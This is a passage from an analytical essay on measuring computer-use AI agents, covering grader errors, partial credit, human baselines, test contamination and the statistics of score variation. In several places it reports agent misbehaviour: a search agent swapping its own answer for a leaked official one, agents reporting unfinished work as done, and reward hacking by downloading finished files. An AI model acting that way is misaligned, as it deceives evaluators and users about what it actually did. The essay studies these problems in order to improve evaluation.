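Rosset and colleagues were testing their own judge against its rivals, and the judges used different models (GPT-4o for WebVoyager, o4-mini for WebJudge and GPT-5.2 for the new one), which may account for some of the improvement. But AgentRewardBench, which they cite, independently supports their warning about older judges. In its collection of 1,302 runs with expert labels, no model judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least three in ten of the runs each judge marked as successful were failures.

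A judge's earlier test results may not carry over to new runs either. The WebVoyager judge agreed with people on 85.3% of verdicts in an earlier sample of 300 tasks. But it reads only the agent's final answer, not its full list of actions, so it can wrongly pass agents that report unfinished work as done.

Even an accurate judge needs a definition of success, which is partly a matter of convention. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table through the booking site Resy, and the agent books one through OpenTable. Rosset and colleagues would normally count this as a success because the user mainly wanted a table, but a company that may only buy from approved suppliers would count it as a failure.

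### WebArena Verified

A team led by ServiceNow researchers has revised WebArena to fix many of these problems. According to *WebArena Verified*, the team audited all 812 tasks, repaired graders that didn't match the task instructions and rewrote ambiguous requests. For tasks that change something, the new graders also check the state of the system behind the website. On the one agent the team reports results for, false negatives (successes the grader rejects) fell by about 11%.

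The new version, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, removes both model judges and simple text matching. According to its online documentation, an agent must give its answer in a fixed format, and a script converts dates, currencies and similar values to a standard form before comparing them. In a task about monthly order counts, for example, "Jan" and "January" both match. The grader also reads a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site, so testers can re-grade old runs without running the agent again.

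Some of the changes make the benchmark stricter. The original test could pass an agent that opened the right page but never reported the information the user had asked for. The agent now has to state whether it was retrieving information, changing something or just navigating, and it fails the task if it chooses wrongly. This catches agents that misunderstood the request, but it could also fail one that did the work and chose the wrong label.

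The same behaviour may therefore score higher or lower on the revised version than on the original, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The version number also matters, since the paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while the documentation gives 258 for a subset with the same name.

### Full completion and partial credit

Claude Opus 4.8's two scores on OSWORLD 2.0, 20.6% for full completion and 54.8% with partial credit, come from the same runs. They can be combined to estimate how far the agent got when it didn't finish. If F is the full-completion rate and P the average partial score, the average on the unfinished workflows is

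(P − F) / (1 − F) = (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 43%.

*MyPCBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 55.4% of its 184 tasks and earned 81.8% of the points. That works out to about 59% of the points on the tasks it didn't fully complete. Whether partial completion is useful depends on the task. A spreadsheet with a few cells missing may still save someone an hour, but if the agent fills in an expense claim and never submits it, the employee doesn't get reimbursed.

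*OSWorld-Pro* shows that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. It tracks agents' progress through a series of subgoals instead of checking only the final state. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks, the score mentioned earlier, and completed 85.6% of the subgoals. Its 83.4% on OSWorld comes from different tasks, so neither figure is a re-grading of that score.

| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
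|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.8% | 92.8% |

All four Claude models score higher than all three GPT-5.6 models on whole tasks and lower than all three on subgoals. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.64. The whole-task differences are small relative to the standard error, which is about 2.5 points for a score from 305 tasks, but the gap between the two families is clearer on subgoals.

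The Claude models' missed subgoals seem to be concentrated in fewer tasks. Claude Opus 5 left 24.3% of tasks incomplete and missed 14.4% of subgoals, so a typical incomplete task lacked more than half of its subgoals. GPT-5.6 Luna left 25.6% of tasks incomplete but missed 6.8% of subgoals, so a typical incomplete task lacked roughly a quarter. These fractions are rough estimates because some tasks have more subgoals than others. If a person will finish whatever the agent leaves undone, Luna may be the better choice even though it completes slightly fewer tasks.

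The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to the model family that leads on subgoals, so it may have favoured related models. *OSWorld-Pro* argues that favouritism is unlikely because Sol ranked itself below four other models, but that ranking covers only whole tasks. On subgoals, Sol ranked the three GPT-5.6 models first. Its verdicts matched human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% for a second human reviewer. However, with about nine subgoals per task, a single wrong verdict can change whether the whole task counts as complete.

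### Human scores

Developers often describe an agent as being above or below human level, but the people in these studies had very different preparation.

| Benchmark | Human success rate | Who took the test |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 72.4% | computer science students who had not used the software |
| UI-CUBE, complex tasks | 61.2% | people with no experience of the applications |
| WorkArena++ | 93.9% | people with brief training |

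The OSWorld students took the test before the 2025 repairs, so some of their failures may have been correct work that the old graders rejected. If the 17.5% rate applied to their failures, their score would be about 77%, and the old graders may well have wrongly rejected a larger share. An agent that scores 75% on the repaired test is therefore not clearly ahead of the students.

The UI-CUBE average is odd. Cristescu and colleagues report human results for seven groups of simple tasks, six groups of complex ones, and a project board (Kanban) that their table lists as simple. The six complex groups average 54.7%. The published 61.2% is the plain average of those six and the Kanban group, where people succeeded every time and took 12.5 seconds on average. The paper's description of the benchmark does count Kanban as an enterprise application, so including it may have been deliberate. The agents'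 scores on complex tasks may include it too, in which case removing it only from the human average would be unfair to the agents. (The seven-group average also explains the 61.2% better than 41 successes in 67 tasks, the match suggested earlier, so only the agents' rates still point to a scored set of 67.)

Cristescu and colleagues call the human testers' success rate of 61.2% a realistic ceiling for current AI systems. That seems wrong, given why the testers failed. Some tasks took more than 150 steps, and one mistake made the whole attempt fail. Testers also had to type some results by hand in JSON, a data format in which a missing bracket can invalidate the answer. According to ServiceNow's documentation, modern language models rarely struggle with JSON. An agent could therefore beat these testers partly by formatting data better, without understanding the business process any better.

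The WorkArena++ testers had at least some training on the platform, so of the three groups, they are the most like employees who use a system at work. An agent that scored 80% on all three tests would be above the human level on OSWorld and UI-CUBE but almost 14 points below it on WorkArena++.

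## Checking for prior exposure to the test

An agent may score well because it has already encountered the tasks, the answers or the software. This exposure is contamination if it raises the agent's score more than its ability. Exposure is harder to check than task choice, settings or grading because developers rarely publish their training data. The table lists the five ways exposure can happen and the benchmarks most at risk from each.

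| Form of exposure | Most at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks or answers in training data | older public benchmarks, mostly general | WebArena has been public since 2023 and OSWorld since April 2024 |
| Training on copies of the software | both kinds, especially a vendor-built suite that ranks the vendor's own agent | OSWorld's applications are mostly free, and a vendor knows its own product best |
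| Repeated tuning of a scaffold | OSWorld and vendor-built suites | many teams compete on OSWorld, and a vendor can practise before it publishes |
| Answers found online during a run | OSWorld and tests on the live web | the agent has an internet connection |
| Answers or logs inside a company | a company's own tests | the agent may be able to search the files that hold the answers |

### Test tasks in the training data

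XLANG Lab keeps OSWorld's tasks on GitHub and the graders' reference files on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. A developer who collects training data from the web could accidentally include these tasks and files. Epoch AI rates OSWorld's contamination risk as medium.

The clearest evidence that test sets enter training data comes from tests that don't involve computer use. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test set. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions and an original typo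 ("examble"). DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1%.

ERNIE had the highest average of the four models over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2. When Qin and colleagues counted every leaked item as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. That correction is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway. Reproducing an item also doesn't always prove that it leaked. All four models reproduced 13–14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model shown one can often write the other.

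The same researchers found signs of exposure in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which they tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks whose grading rules are partly hidden. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. When Kimi worked on the tasks normally, an automatic judge found hidden rules in its reasoning or answers on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

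Vocal ranges are weak evidence on their own, because a model could know the conventional ranges for choirs from music books. An earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, which Qin and colleagues cite, provides stronger evidence. After the investigators edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi kept following the old rule.

Knowing the grader could also help an agent on OSWorld. In the car-rental task described earlier, an agent trained on the scoring script could choose noon, which the user never mentions, without understanding the request any better. Noon might also be the website's default, so one such success would be weak evidence of exposure. Exposure could therefore be another reason agents pass faulty tasks, although no published evidence links it to a particular OSWorld score.

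Specialised suites have some protection against prior exposure if they are new or vary their details. WorkArena changes the values in its tasks, so a memorised answer would rarely be correct, though a memorised route through the menus would still work.

### Practice on copies of business software

AI companies also train models to use software by having them practise in reinforcement learning environments. Each environment combines a real or simulated application with tasks and a grader, and the company adjusts the model to favour the attempts that score well. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at firms that build these environments. They reported that office work, such as navigating Salesforce, filing reports and editing spreadsheets, was a major area of growth.

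A basic replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and one replica can support hundreds of them. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much. Sellers often don't know exactly how customers use the replicas, so outsiders have little chance of finding out whether a model was trained on a Salesforce replica before it was tested on SCUBA.

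Software companies can build such environments themselves. Salesforce has announced eVerse, a simulated business in which it trains and measures agents. The SCUBA results discussed earlier don't include a Salesforce agent, so eVerse can't have given the company an advantage there. A future Salesforce entry would need a clear statement of what the agent had practised on.

Training an agent on the software used in a benchmark is not cheating in itself, since a company that uses Salesforce benefits if its agent has learned Salesforce. But the score can mislead a buyer who takes it as evidence about other software, depending on how far the training carries over.

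In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. The agent worked by calling tools, not by using a screen. Its success rate on 150 new tasks at the same company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on τ²-Bench Retail, another customer-service test, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, which covers 32 applications.

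The model clearly learned something useful beyond one company's database. Training also moved it from 8 points below Claude Opus 4.5 to 3 points above it on the home test, but Claude had not had the same practice, so that lead may not hold for a buyer with different software. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training environments, and they did not compare theirs with a simpler one. *AgentMercury* (2026), by another team, offers some support for the idea that such training carries over to new work. After training in synthetic business environments, a small model improved in seven of eight areas of office work that were new to it.

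### An experiment with computer-use agents

*SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, because its agents used a mouse and keyboard. The team had AI agents write 182 desktop applications in twelve categories, including mail, spreadsheets and image editing. They then trained three copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on recordings of successful work. One copy learned from OSWorld's own applications, one from the synthetic applications, and one from both. The first two copies each started with 3,715 recordings, before the team removed overlong examples.

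All the models then attempted 244 OSWorld tasks and 120 tasks in the synthetic applications. A task counted as complete if at least one of three tries succeeded.

| Training | OSWorld | Synthetic applications |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| OSWorld's applications | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| Synthetic applications | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| Both, with twice as many recordings | 58.6% | 47.5% |

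Most of the gain on OSWorld did not require practice on its applications. Practice on synthetic software alone added 15.6 points, and the real applications added another 4.5. The difference was smaller for the average single attempt, at 48.1% against 46.8%. The model that had practised on LibreOffice's spreadsheet and slide programs completed 13 more tasks in them than the other model did, but only 11 more across all of OSWorld, so those two programs account for its entire lead.

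Jin and colleagues describe OSWorld as strictly "out-of-domain" for the model that trained on synthetic software. That is generous, because eight of the twelve categories correspond to applications in OSWorld, and the synthetic programs reproduce many of the same functions. The experiment shows that skill carries over from one spreadsheet program to another. It doesn't show that the same skill would carry over to hospital billing. It also measures practice on the applications, not leaked answers. (If any of the OSWorld recordings came from its test tasks, some of that model's advantage would be contamination.)

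### Tuning a scaffold on a public test

A scaffold can fit a benchmark too closely even if the model has never seen the test. Developers run the test, look at the failures, change the instructions or tools, and keep whatever raises the score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares this to repeated use of a validation set, the data that developers use to choose between versions of a model. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the final version suits those tasks better than new ones.

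Luck adds to the effect. The three OSWorld-Verified runs of OpenCUA-7B given earlier have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If a team tried 20 equally good versions of a scaffold with the same variation and published the best result, that result would on average be about

1.9 × 0.6 = 1.1 points

too high. (The expected maximum of 20 draws from a normal distribution is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.) Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and the calculation leaves out any tuning to individual tasks, which could add much more.

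OSWorld's popularity makes it an obvious target for tuning. Moonshot, OpenAI, ByteDance, Anthropic and Simular reported problems with its tasks to XLANG Lab. Their reports improved the test, but also show that the companies being ranked had studied individual tasks. The lab also says some testers altered tasks to get higher scores. The lab's own centralized runs prevent this tampering but can't undo months of tuning.

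A vendor that builds its own benchmark can tune its agent on the tasks for months before anyone else sees them, and there may be no outside record of the tuning.

### Answers found during a run

Agents that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers while they are taking it. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on question sets whose answers are online. The agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the official answer and submitted the official one instead.

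A higher score on those questions wouldn't prove that the copies helped, since the questions might be easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Blocking the site also revealed an effect on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where a simple comparison had shown no benefit from the copies.

The effect on a total score can be small. A 15-point fall on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall result by only half a point. But the team looked only for suspicious addresses on one website, so it probably missed other copies. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that every benchmark it examined had some contamination, and that answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older medical test were available online.

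OSWorld has the same weakness, because its machines are online. Epoch AI points out that an agent could download a task's finished file and pass without doing the work, though it knew of no agent that had. About 10% of the tasks need live web data, so testers can't just disconnect the machine. WebArena is easier to protect, since its websites are local copies and testers can block the rest of the internet. Testers can take the same precaution with a business benchmark that runs in a closed copy of the software.

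Downloading the finished file would also be reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of a training environment and took many rounds of checking to achieve. They also thought that models' behaviour had improved over the previous year. Benchmarks need the same checks, because an agent that finds a single accessible answer can outscore one that does the work.

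### Leaks inside a company

Private tests can leak too. Dong and colleagues describe two risks in closed business settings. In "internal leakage", the answers are in files the agent can search. If a company tests an agent on last year's invoices, for example, the approved entries may still be in the ledger or someone's email. In "process leakage", records of earlier tests become training data, so the next version of the agent has already seen the tasks.

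Dong and colleagues credit both company risks to Han and colleagues, but that paper is about the public web and describes neither. Its closest point is that shared search logs can spread test questions. Dong and colleagues therefore support the two risks only with their own reasoning, and don't measure how often either occurs. Both risks are plausible enough to justify checking the search index and the supplier's rules on reusing logs.

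### What each test for exposure can prove

The most natural way to check for prior exposure is to test models on new tasks that are as hard as the old ones. LiveBrowseComp, a test for web-search agents, used facts from the previous 90 days. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, people took about as long on it as on the older BrowseComp and solved a similar number of tasks, while models scored lower. The models' lower scores are therefore probably not because the tasks were harder. On BrowseComp, however, the models may have relied on facts learned in training without having seen the questions themselves.

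Another method is to change tasks that models may have seen. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops suggest that the models had adapted to the original tasks, but the new requirements may also be harder. The comparison included no human testers or unexposed model to show how far scores would drop from added difficulty alone.

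For computer-use agents, a tester could rename the files, move the buttons and change the values while leaving the work the same. The effect of exposure would then be roughly

(agent's old score − agent's new score) − (reference's old score − reference's new score),

where the reference is a group of people or a model that can't have seen the original. No published experiment appears to have done this for OSWorld or for a business suite.

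Private tasks can reveal exposure if the benchmark's makers divide one pool at random and publish only half. A much higher score on the public half would then be strong evidence of exposure. However, outsiders can't check the hidden tasks for grading errors, and the tasks don't stay private if a developer keeps the ones its model receives during testing.

Release dates can rule out training on a benchmark's published tasks. The models in the original SCUBA results came out before the benchmark, so they can't have trained on those tasks. All the current models came out long after OSWorld. Comparing the two scores could therefore overstate the gap, because the model may have seen OSWorld's tasks but almost certainly had not seen SCUBA's.

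OSWorld's revisions might allow a similar comparison. XLANG Lab has changed more than 10% of the instructions since July 2025, so a researcher could check whether older models do unusually well on the unchanged tasks. The result would be hard to interpret, because the tasks the lab chose to change may originally have been unusually faulty.

Developers can also search their own training data for test material. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to detect identical passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. This kind of check does not cover what the underlying model had already learned. Some benchmark makers add a canary string to their files, a unique marker that lets developers filter those files out of training data, but Han and colleagues found copies with the string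 removed.

Records of runs give the most direct evidence. If an agent opens the page with the answers, or follows a hidden rule it could not have worked out, that is hard to explain without prior exposure or copying. XLANG Lab publishes records of its verified runs, so readers can search them for downloads of OSWorld's reference files. A clean record rules out copying during that run, but not memorisation in training.

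### Why a drop in score doesn't prove contamination

Unfamiliar software and longer tasks can make an agent score far lower on a business suite than on OSWorld, even if it never memorised OSWorld. In the SoftwareGym experiment, the model with no extra training scored 15.6 points lower on the synthetic applications than on OSWorld. After practice on OSWorld's applications, the model improved on both tests, but the gap widened to 28.1 points. A wider gap can therefore be a sign of useful learning that helped more on OSWorld than on the other test.

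Jin and colleagues' results for other models show how much the drop depends on the agent.

| Model | OSWorld | Synthetic applications | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 74.2% | +0.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | 62.5% | −1.0 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 79.5% | 60.0% | −19.5 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 35.3% | 14.2% | −21.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 33.2% | 9.2% | −24.0 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 56.6% | 19.2% | −37.4 |

The scores of OpenCUA-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell by almost as much here as they did between OSWorld and SCUBA. These programs were ordinary mail clients, music players and text editors, so something other than Salesforce must be able to cause most of such a drop. The small models may have overfitted to OSWorld's applications, or they may just be bad at adapting to new screens. GPT-5.4's steady score doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the closely related GPT-5.5 designed and wrote the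 synthetic software, which may have made it easier for GPT-5.4 to use.

A short calculation shows how little a drop adds to the case for contamination. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent's general score is contaminated. Suppose also that a contaminated agent would show a large drop 95% of the time and a clean one 80% of the time, because the business tasks are longer and the software is new to it. After seeing a large drop, the buyer should put the chance of contamination at

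(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 34%.

The inputs are invented, but the answer will barely move whenever clean agents are also likely to score lower.

Some evidence suggests that contamination is not the main reason the strongest models score high. Several came close to a perfect score on Artificial Analysis's unreleased office tasks, and Claude Opus 5 lost less than 8 points on the longer tasks of OSWorld-Pro. If OSWorld-Pro is about as strict as OSWorld, contamination is unlikely to have inflated the model's OSWorld score by much.

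## Measuring variation between workflows and repeated runs

Even a correctly graded score with no contamination is an average over a limited set of tasks, often from a single run. Other tasks or a second run would have given a different number. In business software, this variation has three sources. The first is variation between workflows, as when an agent is good at ordering laptops but bad at filing expense claims. The second is variation between tasks in the same workflow. For example, the agent may handle an expense claim for a taxi receipt but not one for a hotel bill in a foreign currency. The third is variation between repeated runs, because the agent may file a claim correctly in one run and get the same claim wrong in the next.

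Suppose a test has W workflows, m tasks per workflow and k runs of each task. The variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is then

σ²_W / W + σ²_T / (W × m) + σ²_R / (W × m × k),

where σ²_W is the variance between workflows, σ²_T the variance between tasks of one workflow, and σ²_R the variance between runs of one task. A tester who repeats every task ten times shrinks only the last term, while one who adds workflows shrinks all three.

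### Results by workflow

Several results given earlier include scores for separate groups of tasks, and these can lie far from the average.

| Test and agent | Average | A group with a high score | A group with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthAdminBench, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's tools | 36.3% | 73% of equipment orders | 25% of refused claims |
| WorkArena, GPT-4o | 42.7% | 77.8% of catalogue orders | 0% of list-filtering tasks |
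| Artificial Analysis's office tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% on 50 tasks | about half the points on two tasks |

Claude Opus 5.5 lost points only on the two line-following tasks described earlier, so its 98% doesn't reflect occasional small slips. According to Artificial Analysis, those tasks also account for more than 90% of GPT-6 Astra's losses and more than 80% of GPT-6.1 Terra's. They therefore determine the order of the leading models, which a company that wants help with spreadsheets can ignore.

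Averages can also hide tasks that no model does well. In AA-Briefcase, another test from Artificial Analysis, models must sort through thousands of messy files and produce finished documents. No model scored above 50% on 31 of its 91 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks.

Breaking results down by workflow is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. In HealthAdminBench, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 11 of 15 equipment orders, 23 of 60 prior authorisations and 15 of 60 refused claims. At the overall success rate of 36.3%, the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), is 0.231. Differences between the three types of work account for 0.021 of that, about 9%. The rest comes from differences between tasks of the same type and from chance in each run. Knowing that a task is a refused claim therefore lowers the expected success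 rate but doesn't help much in predicting whether the agent will complete that particular claim.

### The margin around a success rate

Agent-S2.5 completed 39% of SCUBA's 300 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 300) = 5.5 points,

giving a range of roughly 33% to 45%. But SCUBA's tasks come from 60 templates of five, and an agent that can't find the right settings page will probably fail all five tasks that need it. Let r be the correlation between results within a template. At r = 0, two tasks from one template are no more alike than any other two, and at r = 1 they always have the same result. With m tasks per template, the margin grows by a factor of

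√(1 + (m − 1) × r).

If r is 0.5, the factor is √3 and the margin becomes 9.6 points. The 300 tasks then carry as much information as 100 independent ones.

The value r = 0.5 is an assumption. Dai and colleagues chose values to make tasks from one template differ in difficulty. For example, one version might require extra scrolling to find a record, and another might require tracking more checkboxes. These differences should keep r below 1, but the tasks still share most of their menus and steps. The margin would be 7.4 points at r = 0.2 and 11.3 points at r = 0.8.

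The margin of error also depends on what the reader wants to predict. The 9.6-point margin applies when the reader treats the 60 templates as a sample of Salesforce work in general. A company that uses exactly those 60 workflows, and only wants to know how the agent would do with new names and values, can leave out the variation between templates, which gives a margin of about 3.9 points at the same r.

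Large task counts can be especially misleading when there are few templates. WorkArena can produce 19,912 task instances from only 33 templates. For an agent with a success rate of 42.7% and r = 0.5, running every instance would still leave a margin of error of about 12 points when estimating its success rate on other kinds of ServiceNow work.

Very small samples need a different formula, because the simple one gives a margin of zero when an agent passes everything. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For an observed rate p in n tasks, with z = 1.96, its limits are

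(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Four successes in eight tasks are compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 78%. Even eight successes in eight tasks are compatible with a true rate as low as 68%.

The same formula helps to judge results for individual workflows, which are usually based on few tasks. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 48–89% on equipment orders and 16–37% on refused claims. These ranges don't overlap, so the agent is very likely better at equipment orders. But its 73% score on equipment orders is a poor estimate of the share it would complete in daily use, and both ranges would be wider if many of the tasks share a pattern.

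### Dividing the variation among models, tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks

A margin of error applies to one agent's score. Someone comparing agents also needs to know whether their ranking would change with different tasks or a different scaffold. Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, was designed for this kind of problem. An exam mark depends on the student, the questions and the examiner. The method estimates how much each contributes to the variation in marks, then calculates how stable the ranking of students would be with more questions or examiners.

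Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the method to AI agents, with models in place of students. They used 30,859 recorded runs from 22 benchmarks. Nine benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many models under common conditions, and 13 from Harbor-Index, the collection of difficult agent tasks described earlier. The main results come from the nine Leaderboard benchmarks, which cover 54 models (counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds. The team used the Harbor-Index data, which has only a handful of tasks per benchmark, to check one finding.

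For a single benchmark, the ranking reliability of the models is

Eρ²_M = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_IMA,e/(n_i × n_a)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Eρ²_M is the ranking reliability, from 0 to 1. It equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would average over all similar tasks and scaffolds.
- σ²_M is the variance from lasting differences between models (M), which is the signal.
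- σ²_IM is the variance that arises because some models do unusually well on particular tasks (I, for "item").
- σ²_MA is the variance that arises because some models work unusually well with particular scaffolds (A, for "agent scaffold").
- σ²_IMA,e is the remaining variance, from specific combinations of task, model and scaffold and from chance (e, for "error").
- n_i is the number of tasks, and n_a the number of scaffolds.

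All the variances are on a log-odds scale, not in percentage points. The formula has no term for tasks that are hard for every model, because such tasks lower all scores together and leave the models' ranking unchanged.

Hardy and colleagues count the scaffold's contribution as signal instead of noise when they rank complete systems, each a fixed pairing of model and scaffold. This makes a large difference in their results for the nine benchmarks.

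| Benchmark | Work tested | Models | Models, with unlimited similar tasks | Complete systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | tasks on live websites | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
| AssistantBench | time-consuming web research | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| GAIA | questions that need browsing, files and code | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| USACO | programming contests | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | software repair | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
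| τ-bench Airline | airline customer service | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| ScienceAgentBench | scientific data analysis | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproducing published results | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, so a buyer who will use the exact system on the leaderboard can expect a similar ranking on new tasks of the same kind. For the underlying models, it ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. A buyer who plans to put the top-ranked model into a different scaffold can rely on the ranking much less, especially for work on websites.

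Adding tasks would barely raise reliability, because the formula divides σ²_MA only by the number of scaffolds. Even with unlimited tasks, the largest gain would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, would gain 0.005.

The individual figures for models are rough, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, a related measure of how consistently two scaffolds rank models in the same order is 0.151, with a 95% range from 0.004 to 0.577. Reliability also falls when models are close in ability, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is badly made.

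### Pooling several benchmarks

A ranking across many kinds of work needs extra terms, because some models do unusually well on a particular benchmark (B). With n_b benchmarks of n_i tasks each, the noise in the denominator becomes

σ²_BM/n_b + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_BMA/(n_b × n_a) + σ²_IM/(n_b × n_i) + σ²_BIMA,e/(n_b × n_i × n_a).

Here σ²_BM is the variance from pairings of model and benchmark, and σ²_BMA is the variance from combinations of benchmark, model and scaffold. The last term is again the remaining variance. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the total number of tasks fixed, reliability rises from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 when the tasks are spread over all nine.

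Their average estimates make the reason easy to see. The variance is 0.61 for lasting differences between models, 0.27 for model and benchmark, 0.13 for model and scaffold, 0.30 for all three together, 0.77 for model and task, and 3.29 for the remainder. With 100 tasks from one benchmark and one scaffold, reliability is

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30 + 0.04) = 0.45.

If the same 100 tasks come from nine benchmarks, the 0.27 and the 0.30 are each divided by nine:

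0.61 / (0.61 + 0.03 + 0.13 + 0.03 + 0.04) = 0.72.

The published figures differ slightly because the team calculated them from the full range of estimates rather than from averages. Most of the remaining noise comes from the scaffold. Running the same tasks in a second scaffold would raise the result to about 0.82 and roughly double the cost.

Pooling can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of 0.71. The pooled ranking also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of scores did. That evidence is weaker because three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models.

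### How far these results apply to computer use

The 22 benchmarks do not include OSWorld, WebArena, WorkArena, SCUBA, UI-CUBE or HealthAdminBench. Online-Mind2Web and AssistantBench, where agents work on websites, are the closest to computer use. τ-bench Airline involves business work, but its agents change bookings by calling functions and never see a screen. Much of the rest tests programming or science. The figures therefore can't be applied directly to a Salesforce or desktop score.

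The general point about scaffolds probably carries over, because the same model's computer-use scores also change considerably with its tools. The argument for pooling carries over less well. Pooling suits someone who wants the best model across many kinds of work. A company that will use an agent only in Salesforce wants to measure a model's particular strength in Salesforce, so averaging that strength away would make the ranking less useful.

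In one version of the analysis, the pairing of task and scaffold accounted for about 5% of all variation in results, and the pairing of task and model for less than 1%. This suggests that changing the scaffold can make an agent fail at workflows it used to complete, even if its average score stays the same.

Hardy and colleagues could not measure variation between repeated runs, because their data rarely contains two runs of the same model, scaffold and task. Any such variation is part of the remainder in their formulas.

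### Succeeding on every attempt

An office that uses an agent for the same job every week needs it to succeed each time. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If p_t is the chance of success on task t, and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = average of (p_t)^k over all tasks.

A tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. To estimate the chance that k attempts at the task would all succeed, the tester divides the number of ways to pick k of the c successful runs by the number of ways to pick k of all n runs. With four successes in five runs, for example, the estimate for two attempts is 6/10, or 60%.

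Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how consistently they complete each task. For example, agent A might always succeed on 80 of 100 tasks and always fail on the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task.

| | Average success | All five attempts succeed | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 33% | more than 99.9% |

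A company could give agent A the 80 tasks it can do and leave the other 20 to staff. With agent B, someone would have to check every result. Agent B is the better choice only if checking takes little work and a failed attempt does no harm.

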